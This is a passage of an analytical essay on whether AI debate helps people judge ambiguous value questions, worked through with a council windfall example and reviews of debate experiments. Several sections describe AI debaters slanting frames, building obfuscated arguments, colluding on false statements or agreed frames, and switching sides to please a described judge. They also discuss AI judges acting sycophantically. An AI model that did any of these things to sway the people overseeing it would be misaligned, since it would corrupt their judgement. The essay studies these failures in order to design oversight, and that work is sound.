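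Debate is still somewhat useful here because the council can check whether a position is consistent. If the debater for A says that the town should always put present residents first, the opponent can ask why the council pays into a pension fund. The debater for A must then narrow the principle or explain the exception. This rules out some bad arguments, but thoughtful people can hold either view of the windfall without contradicting themselves.

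The narrowing may also suit value questions badly. In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, finding one flaw in an opponent's case is enough to win, even if the opponent made several other arguments. That makes sense when a conclusion depends on every step. But the case for A may rest on many small considerations, so exposing one exaggeration doesn't show that B is better. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They also say that a debater could summarise how all the evidence adds up and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when considerations combine by simple addition, as they do in the weight model, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure that it works in general. Even with addition, no fact would settle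 a challenge to one of the weights.

### What the proposers say about moral questions

Irving and colleagues informally tried a debate game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel to the judge. Lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play. But Irving and colleagues accept that someone could believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. In particular, they ask whether arguments can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with.

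One of their worries is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Another is that the judge might change sides after every statement until the end. They would count that as a failure of the debate, and suggest detecting it by asking for the judge's opinion at several points. This could easily happen on an ambiguous value question, because the judge may favor one side only slightly, so each new speech can change their mind.

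Debaters can also argue that a question has no confident answer. In the holiday example from the 2018 paper, one debater could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. In the windfall debate, a debater could say the same about relief now and security later. The judge should reward this argument only if it survives the opponent's challenge, since otherwise debaters could use it to avoid every hard question. Irving and colleagues admit that people would easily notice if debaters claimed uncertainty too often, but might not notice if they did so too rarely.

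Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. Debates could become less biased if the judge is willing to correct a bias, because an opponent can point it out, but more biased if the judge enjoys hearing it confirmed. They suspect that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and makes things worse below it, though they call this an intuition and don't know which side of it most people are on. They expect some moral disagreements to last even after careful reflection. They also doubt that people have consistent values for a debate to uncover, but think a back-and-forth conversation can still help a judge who relies partly on intuition and emotion.

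They also suggest a way to test debate on value questions without knowing the right answers. In an earlier hiring experiment, researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs with randomly assigned White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The names significantly affected the number of replies. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so an experimenter could check whether a short debate reduces its effect. A town council could test a debate the same way. It doesn't know whether A is better, but it can agree beforehand that its verdict shouldn't depend on whether someone calls the money an "inheritance".

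### The case for having an opponent

The best argument for debate on value questions is that an opponent can attack the slant itself. When the debater for A describes the fund as money kept from people who need it, the debater for B can point out that this description treats the money as already belonging to those people. B's debater can also open with the employer's closure, which a slanted answer might leave for the last line, and describe the whole choice differently, as a town deciding whether to keep a reserve before it loses most of its wages. The council then sees the main opposing framings, which is a large part of what it needs for considered judgement.

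A lone adviser has little reason to provide any of this. A council could instruct it to present both sides, but the same AI would then write both accounts and could make one weaker. An opponent gains by making the other account as strong as possible. An opponent trained on the same game may also recognise techniques that work on judges, including ones the councillors wouldn't notice. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the debate leaves the original question unanswered.

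*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between parties trying to influence a decision-maker brings out information that the decision-maker can verify. A sophisticated decision-maker, who knows which facts matter and what each party wants, may not need competition. For example, a sophisticated council could assume the worst about any figure that the adviser for A declined to give. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, because the competing parties might all prefer to withhold the same fact. The exception most relevant to debate is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Debaters in a zero-sum game meet that condition, since any fact that hurts one helps the other.

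This is good evidence that debate would bring the employer's likely closure to the council's attention. But the result concerns verifiable information, and the council can't verify a debater's claim about how much weight present need should have.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) extend their earlier work on the prosecutor to several persuaders. They find that competition can increase or decrease the information revealed. Competition reveals at least as much as collusion would, whatever the persuaders want, if each persuader can, roughly speaking, make the audience better informed without anyone else's help. Suppose that one debater can reveal only household incomes and the other only household debts, and the council needs both to see who is worst off. Neither debater can show this alone, so competition may reveal less than collusion would. Strict limits on what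 debaters may show could have a similar effect.

In slides on this work, Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that adversarial courts, free-speech law and rules on media ownership all reflect a long-held belief that competition informs people. Their result supports that belief only under certain conditions. It also compares competition with collusion, so a debate could pass the test and still leave the council without much of what it needs to know.

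### Two debaters in the weight model

Adding a second debater to the earlier weight model shows how well an opponent can correct a frame when no facts are in dispute. The judge's considered weights are still 0.48 for present need and 0.52 for the future. Let a be the weight that the debater for A moves towards present need, and b the weight that the debater for B moves back towards the future. The score becomes

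S = 4(0.48 + a − b) − 4(0.52 − a + b) = −0.16 + 8(a − b)

so only the difference between the two shifts matters. With k still at 5, the results are:

| Shift by A's debater | Shift by B's debater | S | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.16 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0 | +0.24 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.56 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 | 50% |

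When both debaters shift the weights by 0.05, the frames cancel and A's chance of winning returns to 31 per cent, which is what the judge's considered judgement would give. But if the debater for B shifts them by only 0.03, a net shift of 0.02 remains, which is enough to raise A's chance to about 50 per cent.

Both debaters still have an incentive to slant. Slanting improves a debater's chances against an even-handed opponent, as it did for a lone adviser. When the case for B is slanted, slanting the case for A raises A's chances from 6 to 31 per cent. In this model, debate protects the verdict only because the two debaters' distortions happen to be the same size.

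Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters so that they are about equally strong, but one option may still be easier to argue for. Most people can picture a family losing its home more easily than a resident of 2075 who hasn't been born. A council that prides itself on thrift might respond more to the fund. Two equally skilled debaters could therefore produce unequal shifts, and swapping the models between sides wouldn't change which option had the advantage.

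Stronger debaters could make the problem worse, because the better both sides are at framing, the more closely matched they have to be to leave the verdict unchanged. With weak frames, the debater for B had to be 40 per cent less effective than its opponent to lose its advantage (a shift of 0.03 against 0.05). With shifts of 0.18 against 0.20, being 10 per cent less effective is enough.

When a question is clear, a small mismatch between the debaters is harmless, but so is a single adviser's slant. Debate is therefore most reliable on the questions where it adds the least protection over a single adviser.

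The model leaves out the possibility that a debater is penalised when a slant is exposed. Suppose that the debater for B names the slant, and the council takes back the whole 0.05 and moves a further 0.01 towards the future as a penalty. A then wins 23 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 31 per cent it would get from an even description, so slanting no longer helps. A well-run debate should aim for this result. But the council has to tell justified complaints from unjustified ones. If the debater for B can win the same penalty by complaining about an even description, A's chances are 23 per cent either way, and its debater gains nothing by being fair. A complaint about an omitted forecast is easy to check, but a complaint that the family got slightly too much attention is much harder, because the council would need to know how much attention the family deserved.

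### Distortions that suit both debaters

An opponent corrects a distortion only if it expects the correction to help it win. Suppose a week of local news about evictions has led the council to give present need a weight of 0.53 before the debate starts. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. If one chooses A and the other can't move the weights back, the other would win only 23 per cent of the time by arguing for B. If equally skilled, it would win about half the time by also choosing A and trying to argue for it better. Both would then argue for A, and neither would tell the council that the news had affected its judgement. If the second debater could restore the considered weights, it would win 69 per cent of the time by arguing for B, and so would have good reason to choose B.

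Assigning one debater to each option would avoid this problem. Irving and colleagues prefer free choice because they don't want to reward an AI for defending a falsehood. That concern is weaker for an ambiguous value question, since a debater can make an honest case for either side. But assigned sides give the debaters a different shared interest. The best plan might be to spend half of the windfall and invest the rest, and debaters who can win only with A or B have no reason to mention it. Both may also prefer to present the choice as urgent and clear-cut when the council would do better to wait.

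The two AIs can also gain together if their rewards are not strictly opposed. A company might keep whichever debating system its customers enjoy most, and a council may enjoy hearing from both sides that it is unusually wise. Irving and colleagues consider rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but reject the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance. The debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false. On a value question, they could also agree on a frame, which would be even harder to detect.

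### Changing what the debate is about

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people on physics puzzles that had definite answers but confused most judges. One debater had to defend a wrong answer. In free-form debates, this debater sometimes went first and broke the problem down in a misleading way, then filled in the details with true claims. The honest debater found this hard to rebut. Slanted frames can therefore be hard to correct on factual questions as well as questions about values, even when the experimenters know the right answer.

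The team responded by requiring debaters to state their answers and supporting claims at the same time, so neither could set the framework alone. Each could then object to particular claims, and the next round dealt with a single claim and the objection to it. In the windfall debate, the debater for A could no longer rely on the phrase "money kept from people who need it". It would have to state its claim, perhaps that poor residents are entitled to the money, which the debater for B could then dispute. These rules help when the slant depends on a hidden premise, but they help less when it comes from the order and length of the whole answer, because no single claim contains the slant.

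To deal with misleading implications, the team let debaters also argue about which answer was better given everything said in that round. A debater facing true but misleading claims could then challenge the overall impression they gave. For example, the debater for B could point out that its opponent spent nine sentences on the family and one on the employer. The council can count the sentences, but to decide whether that split is misleading, it has to decide how important each consideration is, which is what the debaters disagreed about in the first place. The change therefore makes it riskier to bury an important fact, but gives less protection against modest differences in emphasis.

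The team also asked judges which answer was better instead of which was true, because the truth of a claim can depend on definitions. This suits value questions, since a councillor can think that B is better without believing in any moral truth about windfalls. But it also removes a constraint that applied in the physics debates, where the experimenters could compare the answer that judges thought better with the correct one. For the windfall, "better" could just mean more appealing at the end of the debate, so the instructions would have to name a standard, such as what the councillor expects to think after more reflection.

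It also helps with the conceptual part of value questions to let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. If the debater for A says that the town should help whoever is "worst off", its opponent can ask the copy whether that includes people not yet born. This makes it difficult for a debater to win agreement using one meaning of a term and then apply another.

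### When nobody can point to the flaw

The OpenAI team also found a problem that its new rules did not solve. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which step fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

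A slanted case can be hard to attack for a similar reason. Suppose an answer contains 40 true sentences, and each moves 0.00125 of the weight towards present need. Together they move 0.05, which is enough to reverse the likely verdict. But an opponent who challenges any one sentence will seem to be quibbling. Unlike an obfuscated argument, which has a false step that a more capable debater could find, the slanted answer has no false step.

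Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then challenges one probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Human judgement settles the final round. If one of ten claims is false and neither AI knows which, the estimator can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover can't reliably gain by challenging these estimates, because it doesn't know which claim is false either.

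The protocol works well only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the supporting claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. In their example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a council counted 100 equal considerations and found that 52 favoured B, overturning 2 of the 52 would remove the majority, and the same calculation gives a ρ of 26.

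The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Over three rounds, ρ = 26 would require about 275 times as many debates as ρ = 4. When a prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol is designed to reject them, even if the prover's answer is correct. Rejection seems reasonable for a close value question because it stops an AI from presenting a narrow balance of considerations as a firm conclusion, but the council would still have to choose between A and B.

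The proof also assumes that human judgement gives one fixed answer to each basic question, but framing effects are evidence that it doesn't on some value questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem. They also note that their protocol lacks the argument and counterargument of ordinary debate, in which an opponent would offer a rival frame. If the word "inheritance" moves almost every judge in the same direction, the protocol will treat the resulting judgement as correct.

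## Experiments with human and AI judges of debates

Researchers have run debates between AI models to find out how often an opponent's corrections persuade a real judge, which theory can't show. They usually choose factual questions so that they can count how often the judge picks the right answer. Debates on questions without a known answer are rarer and harder to interpret. In nearly all of these experiments, the debaters are ordinary language models that have been instructed to argue for a side but not trained to win debates.

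### AI debates on moral and other subjective questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the town's problem. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. They asked four models (o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google) each question several times and in different words. They dropped any question where a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145. The models then debated each other in pairs, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged which position was right.

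In some debates, a model chose its side after reading a description of the judge, which Carro and colleagues wrote to clash with the model's own view. For example, when a model thought that doing one's duty mattered more than revenge, they described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models abandoned their own view much more often after reading such a description than when they knew nothing about the judge. Having an opponent did not reliably prevent this. Claude and Gemini switched sides less often in debates than as lone advisers, but the two OpenAI models switched more often.

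The real judge never saw the descriptions and had instructions to be objective, so the experiment shows what the models predicted would work, but not whether it worked. The models also had the explicit goal of convincing the judge. Still, the result supports the earlier worry that debaters who choose their own answers may both pick the one the council already leans towards.

Speaking order also affected the verdicts. In one format the debaters took turns, so the second speaker could answer what the first had just said and had the last word. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 debates in this format, and an unbiased judge would have given the second speaker about 145 wins. In five pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

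The debaters' skill also affected who won. When the debaters wrote their statements simultaneously, o3 had win rates of 61 to 80 per cent against the other models, although every model argued both sides of every question.

Models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given beforehand, both in debates and as lone advisers. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the four models seem to have mostly agreed on which moral rule should win, and the judge may well have agreed with them. If so, a model's own view would tend to win because the judge already held it, however well the model argued.

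The judge's consistency fits this explanation. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same position about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing, compared with 78 per cent when it heard a lone adviser. This is modest evidence for debate, since an opponent seems to have made the verdict depend less on who was speaking. It may just mean, though, that the judge found it easier to keep its own opinion after hearing both sides.

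The most persuasive arguments were not the ones rated highest for quality. Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view, without telling it which were which. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. In the turn-taking debates, each of these differences had less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of arising by chance. The researchers suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. The less popular side of a dilemma may also need more defending. Either way, a council that scored debaters on clarity and evidence might reach a different verdict from one that picked the side it found more convincing.

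The results are least informative about ambiguous and contested questions, which matter most here. Carro and colleagues dropped every question on which wording changed a model's answer, which probably removed many of the ambiguous ones. Some of the remaining questions are hardly contested, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. The debates also had no human judges, who might respond differently to the arguments and the speaking order.

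### Biased styles in front of human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win people over through style. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each debater spoke three times, first presenting selected facts from the story, then making an accusation and finally replying to the other side.

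The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four styles. One style was meant to anchor the judge's view to information from early in the debate. The others used logical fallacies, technical jargon or extra length. The researchers applied each style to the truthful side in some debates and the false side in others, so they could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

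On average, using one of these styles raised a side's support by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant, because few people saw each style.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side with the biased style and moved none away from it. They regenerated any that failed until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected examples, not of a typical long or jargon-filled speech. A capable debater could make the same kind of selection by testing drafts on an AI judge before showing one to the council.

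The other feature probably makes debate look weaker than it is. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the jargon or the fallacy. The experiment shows that hearing two sides doesn't cancel the effect of a biased style, but it didn't test how well an opponent could correct that effect. The longer speeches contained an extra reason, which may have persuaded some people on its merits.

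Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified the side with the biased style. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them from its influence. But participants answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

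In Liu and colleagues' study, participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Some of this difference may come from the stories themselves, because the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two. Carro and colleagues found the opposite effect with their AI judge, even though the second speaker had the last word in both experiments. A designer therefore can't assume that the same position always has the advantage, or correct for it by giving one side a fixed handicap.

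### Where debate has made people more accurate

Other experiments are more favourable to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier ones. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that when debaters argued about a text the judge couldn't see, the judge reached more accurate verdicts than with a lone adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges under similar conditions, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The windfall example is closer to this last case, because the council and the debaters would normally have the same budgets and forecasts.

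In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges with strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. They heard from either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser that argued for the true answer about half the time. The AIs could cite sources, and the judges could ask questions.

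In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues instead chose topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or an exchange with an adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, and only some of them judged a debate alone.

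| Study | Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a lone adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | All | 63% to 70% | 61% to 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream beliefs | 64% to 71% | 63% to 56% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical beliefs | 62% to 69% | 59% to 64% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Non-experts | 41% to 58% | 51% to 49% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges' final accuracy was about 10 points higher with debate than with an adviser. Much of the advantage came from fewer judges abandoning correct answers. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of adviser sessions, compared with 9 per cent of debates. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage of 4.7 points was too small to distinguish from chance.

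This was a limited test of prejudice because the mainstream and sceptical groups were about equally accurate before hearing any arguments. Their general beliefs about COVID-19 therefore did little to determine their answers on these claims. A councillor who has spent years campaigning for the poor would probably start with a much firmer view of the windfall.

The gain from 41 to 58 per cent in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study was statistically significant, but it started from a low base. The people who heard an adviser were 10 points more accurate at the start, so they had less to correct. If the groups had about 92 and 80 people, as the percentages suggest, the final difference of 9 points between debate and the adviser could easily be chance. In another experiment, participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 51 per cent before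 the debate to 58 per cent, which was also not clearly better than guessing.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several judges do better than one. They grouped answers they had already collected from participants and took each group's majority verdict, rather than running a separate experiment with real juries. Debate raised the accuracy of these verdicts from 43 to 63 per cent. When the researchers gave more weight to participants who said they were more confident, debate raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent.

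Discussing the debates did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Small groups of people were right 63 per cent of the time after reading a debate and 62 per cent after discussing it. People who discussed it with two AI models went from 54 to 57 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

Confidence was a useful guide on these questions because confident people were more often right. After the debate, 61 per cent of participants in the pooled results were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Relying on confidence would be hard to justify for the value part of the windfall decision, where being certain that present residents come first doesn't make a councillor more likely to be right.

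Panels of AI judges showed more clearly how discussion can make judges less accurate. The researchers gave some judges true background beliefs about the topic and others false ones, then had them read a debate and discuss it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 17 per cent of the time and a wrong one 9 per cent of the time.

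Mixed panels did better. In panels of seven that combined different models with different assigned personal backgrounds, minority judges gave up correct answers 11 per cent of the time and wrong ones 28 per cent of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so it is unclear which helped. Adding more judges did not reliably help, since panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

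### How easily advocates sway AI judges

Anyone who runs debates on a large scale will probably want to use cheaper AI judges, but these judges have performed inconsistently. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o judges that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs answered correctly up to 78.5 per cent of the time after debates, compared with 70 per cent for the people themselves. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although this could be due to chance.

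Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied legal judgments, which are closer to value questions. They used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The human judges had disagreed on each appeal, so the researchers treated neither verdict as correct. Four AI models of varying ability wrote arguments for both sides of each case. The researchers then gave the facts and two opposing arguments to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and collected about 24,000 verdicts.

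They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge who ignored the arguments should have sided with each advocate about half the time. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests against each other, they define persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

p₂ is how far the stronger advocate's win rate is above one half. If the advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, p₂ is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25.

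All 20 judges were persuadable by this measure. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of 58 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

Some of this influence is legitimate, because a judge should respond to a good point that the other side missed. To test how much legal content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same advocate argue against each other and gave one a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Content therefore explains at least part of the effect, and the rest could come from structure, emphasis or style.

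Changes with no legal importance also affected the verdicts. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the AI judges changed between 11 and 58 per cent of their verdicts. The larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed 11 to 18 per cent. Of the eight judges that consistently favoured one position, three preferred the party they read about first and five preferred the second, although all of them read the same cases.

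A judge can have a low persuadability score without being independent. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, set to do minimal reasoning, had one of the lowest scores, but it changed 58 per cent of its verdicts when the order was reversed. When it read an argument only for the side it had rejected, it switched 82 per cent of the time. It probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so having a better advocate made little difference.

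In tests with one-sided arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11 per cent of the time when it read only the facts and an argument for the other side. That rose to 55 per cent when the prompt also included its earlier verdict, which made the argument look like a user disagreeing with it. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, and think that using two opposing advocates largely removes the problem because the judge has no single user to agree with.

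Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, a news report on an earlier version of the research, overstates what the evidence shows. As Suttle (2026) explains in *Judge Dread?*, nobody knows whether AI judges are more or less persuadable than human judges in the same cases, because finding out would require experiments on human judges.

### What accuracy cannot show about value questions

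Debate seems to help most when it gives judges evidence they can use. Rahman and colleagues found that their debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely on stories or appeals to empathy. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for others. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. These findings give good reason to expect that a debate would improve the council's forecast of whether the large employer will close. But they don't show how well debate works when both sides accept the forecast and disagree about how much the future matters.

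Average accuracy can also hide a style's influence on judges. Suppose judges are right 58 per cent of the time in plain debates, and a biased style adds 9 points to whichever side uses it. If the truthful side uses the style in half of the debates and the false side uses it in the other half, accuracy is 67 per cent in the first group and 49 per cent in the second. The average is still 58 per cent, so an experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the style had no effect.

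A separate panel's considered judgement could serve as an answer key for the value part of the windfall question, but the score would be only as reliable as the panel's process.

A better starting point is the gap in verdicts described earlier for two advisers. In a debate, the experimenter could measure it by switching which side has the stronger debater. If 64 per cent of judges choose A when the stronger debater argues for A, and 44 per cent choose A when it argues for B, the gap is 20 percentage points. The stronger debater wins 64 per cent of the time when arguing for A and 56 per cent when arguing for B. The average is 60 per cent, so p₂ is 0.10. The gap is twice p₂ whenever each debater argues each side equally often.

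This makes it possible to express several of the published results as gaps, including those from experiments with right answers.

| Study | Judges | What the researchers varied | Gap in verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Which answer a lone adviser argued for | 47 points |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Which debater used a biased style | 17 points |
| Suttle and Lillis | AI models | Which side had the stronger advocate | 16 to 42 points |

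The adviser's gap combines Rahman and colleagues' results from different sessions. Judges chose the true answer 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for it and 37 per cent when the adviser argued against it. The gap for Liu and colleagues is twice their 8.6 points, because it compares a side's support when it uses the style with its support when the opponent does. Readers can't use the table to rank the protocols, because the questions, the judges and the factors the researchers varied all differ.

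To compare protocols fairly, an experimenter would use the same value questions, models and kind of judge throughout. Some judges would hear a single adviser argue for A or for B, and others would hear a debate in which the stronger debater argued for A or for B. If the adviser's gap were 21 points, as in the earlier invented experiment, and the debate's gap were 20, the opponent would have done almost nothing to protect judges from a skilled speaker. The experimenter could also reverse the speaking order, give one side a biased style and let the opponent respond to it, or add the reframing test.

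A small gap isn't enough to show good judging, because judges who tossed a coin would have no gap. The experiment should also include some questions where one answer is clearly better, such as whether to help the poorest residents or build the mayor a second house. Good judges would nearly always choose the residents, even when the stronger debater argued for the house. On questions where the answers are close, the experimenter should also check whether the same judge gives the same verdict when nothing has changed. None of these experiments made this comparison between an adviser and a debate with people judging ambiguous value questions.

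## Rules for the exchange and choice of judges

Those experiments don't settle how well debate protects people on ambiguous value questions, so a designer has to choose many of a protocol's rules by reasoning about them. For each rule, the designer can ask which way of winning without a better answer it prevents, and what drawbacks it has.

### Before the exchange

The council should start by separating the factual part of the windfall question from the value part. Otherwise a debater can win the argument about values with a forecast, for example by choosing a method that tends to predict that the large employer will close. The council could hold one debate about the forecasts, record the results with their uncertainty, and bar new figures from the debate about values. Debate has helped judges most when it supplied evidence they lacked, so it suits the forecasts well. The separation takes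 an extra round. It is also never complete, because somebody has to decide whether to forecast the town's finances for twenty years or fifty, and a fifty-year forecast draws attention to later residents. The council should choose the methods itself, because the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example won his extra convictions by designing the investigation.

The council should also fix the wording of the question and the criteria for judging answers, so that a debater can't slip the word "inheritance" into the question or change the standard when it is losing. Supporters of each option could write a draft, and the council could keep only the phrases that both groups accept. The debaters should also have to say whom they mean by "worst off", so that nobody wins by switching between meanings. The council has to fix the form of the answer too, since people in the studies Slovic reviewed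 reversed their preferences when they named prices instead of choosing. However, fixing the wording gives whoever drafts it the influence the debaters have lost, and a bad phrase reaches every judge.

Each judge should write down which considerations matter to them before reading any arguments. This gives the judge something to think about besides the first vivid story, and a judge who wrote "jobs after the employer closes" will notice if neither debater mentions it. Some researchers who evaluate AI answers to factual requests already work in this order. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation*, from the University of New Hampshire, describes a method in which experts decide which pieces of information matter, and a language model then looks for them in large numbers of answers. This is meant to keep the experts from anchoring on the AI's opinion and approving it automatically.

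The debaters shouldn't see the judges' lists. A debater that knew one councillor had written "fairness" and another "thrift" could describe the same option differently to each. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues recorded judges' beliefs before each debate but didn't show them to the debaters.

Writing things down may also make judges defend their first thoughts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when they check AI models more capable than themselves. Asking judges to list considerations first and give a verdict later probably reduces this risk, because they can keep every item on the list and still change how they weigh them. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, judges who were less confident before a debate improved by about 4 percentage points more than confident ones, but the difference could be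 due to chance.

### During the exchange

When debaters take turns, the one who starts can set the terms and the other gets the last word. Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates avoided this by having both sides write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues made the first round simultaneous and allowed debaters to revise their arguments later. With simultaneous turns, however, nobody can answer what appears in the last round. A debater could save its most moving story for that round, so the rules should bar new considerations from it.

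Judges still have to read one statement before the other. If half of them read the case for A first and half read the case for B first, the order gives neither option an overall advantage, although it may still influence each judge. A single judge would have to read everything twice to balance the order. Kenton and colleagues report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that using both orders had little effect on AI judges' accuracy. But average accuracy can hide order effects. In Suttle and Lillis's study, every AI judge changed some of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

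Length limits stop a debater from winning just by writing more. The AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost their advantage over coached human debaters when they had to write roughly as much, and as slowly, as people. In 2026, Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of 100 words, mainly to keep judges' attention. An equal limit may still be unfair. A debater can describe an eviction in 20 words because every judge knows what it is, but explaining how a fund could replace lost wages decades from now takes longer. The council could put the agreed forecasts in a shared document that doesn't count towards the limit, so that both debaters could use their words on values.

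The debaters need the right to challenge each other's descriptions as well as claims. The debater for B could object to "money kept from people who need it" and propose "money set aside for later residents". If its opponent refused the change, half of the judges could read one phrase and half the other. The council could then see whether the wording had affected the verdicts without having to decide which phrase was fair. This requires enough judges to compare two groups, and the replacement phrase also frames the issue.

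A debater might ignore a justified challenge. The rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) treat an argument as conceded if the opponent never answers it. If applied to frames, this rule would reward a debater for raising more challenges than its opponent had space to answer, so each side should get only one or two.

The cross-examination that OpenAI's team added to debate in 2020 offers some precedent for challenges of this kind. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that more recent experiments with people haven't used cross-examination, and lists replicating its benefit as an open problem.

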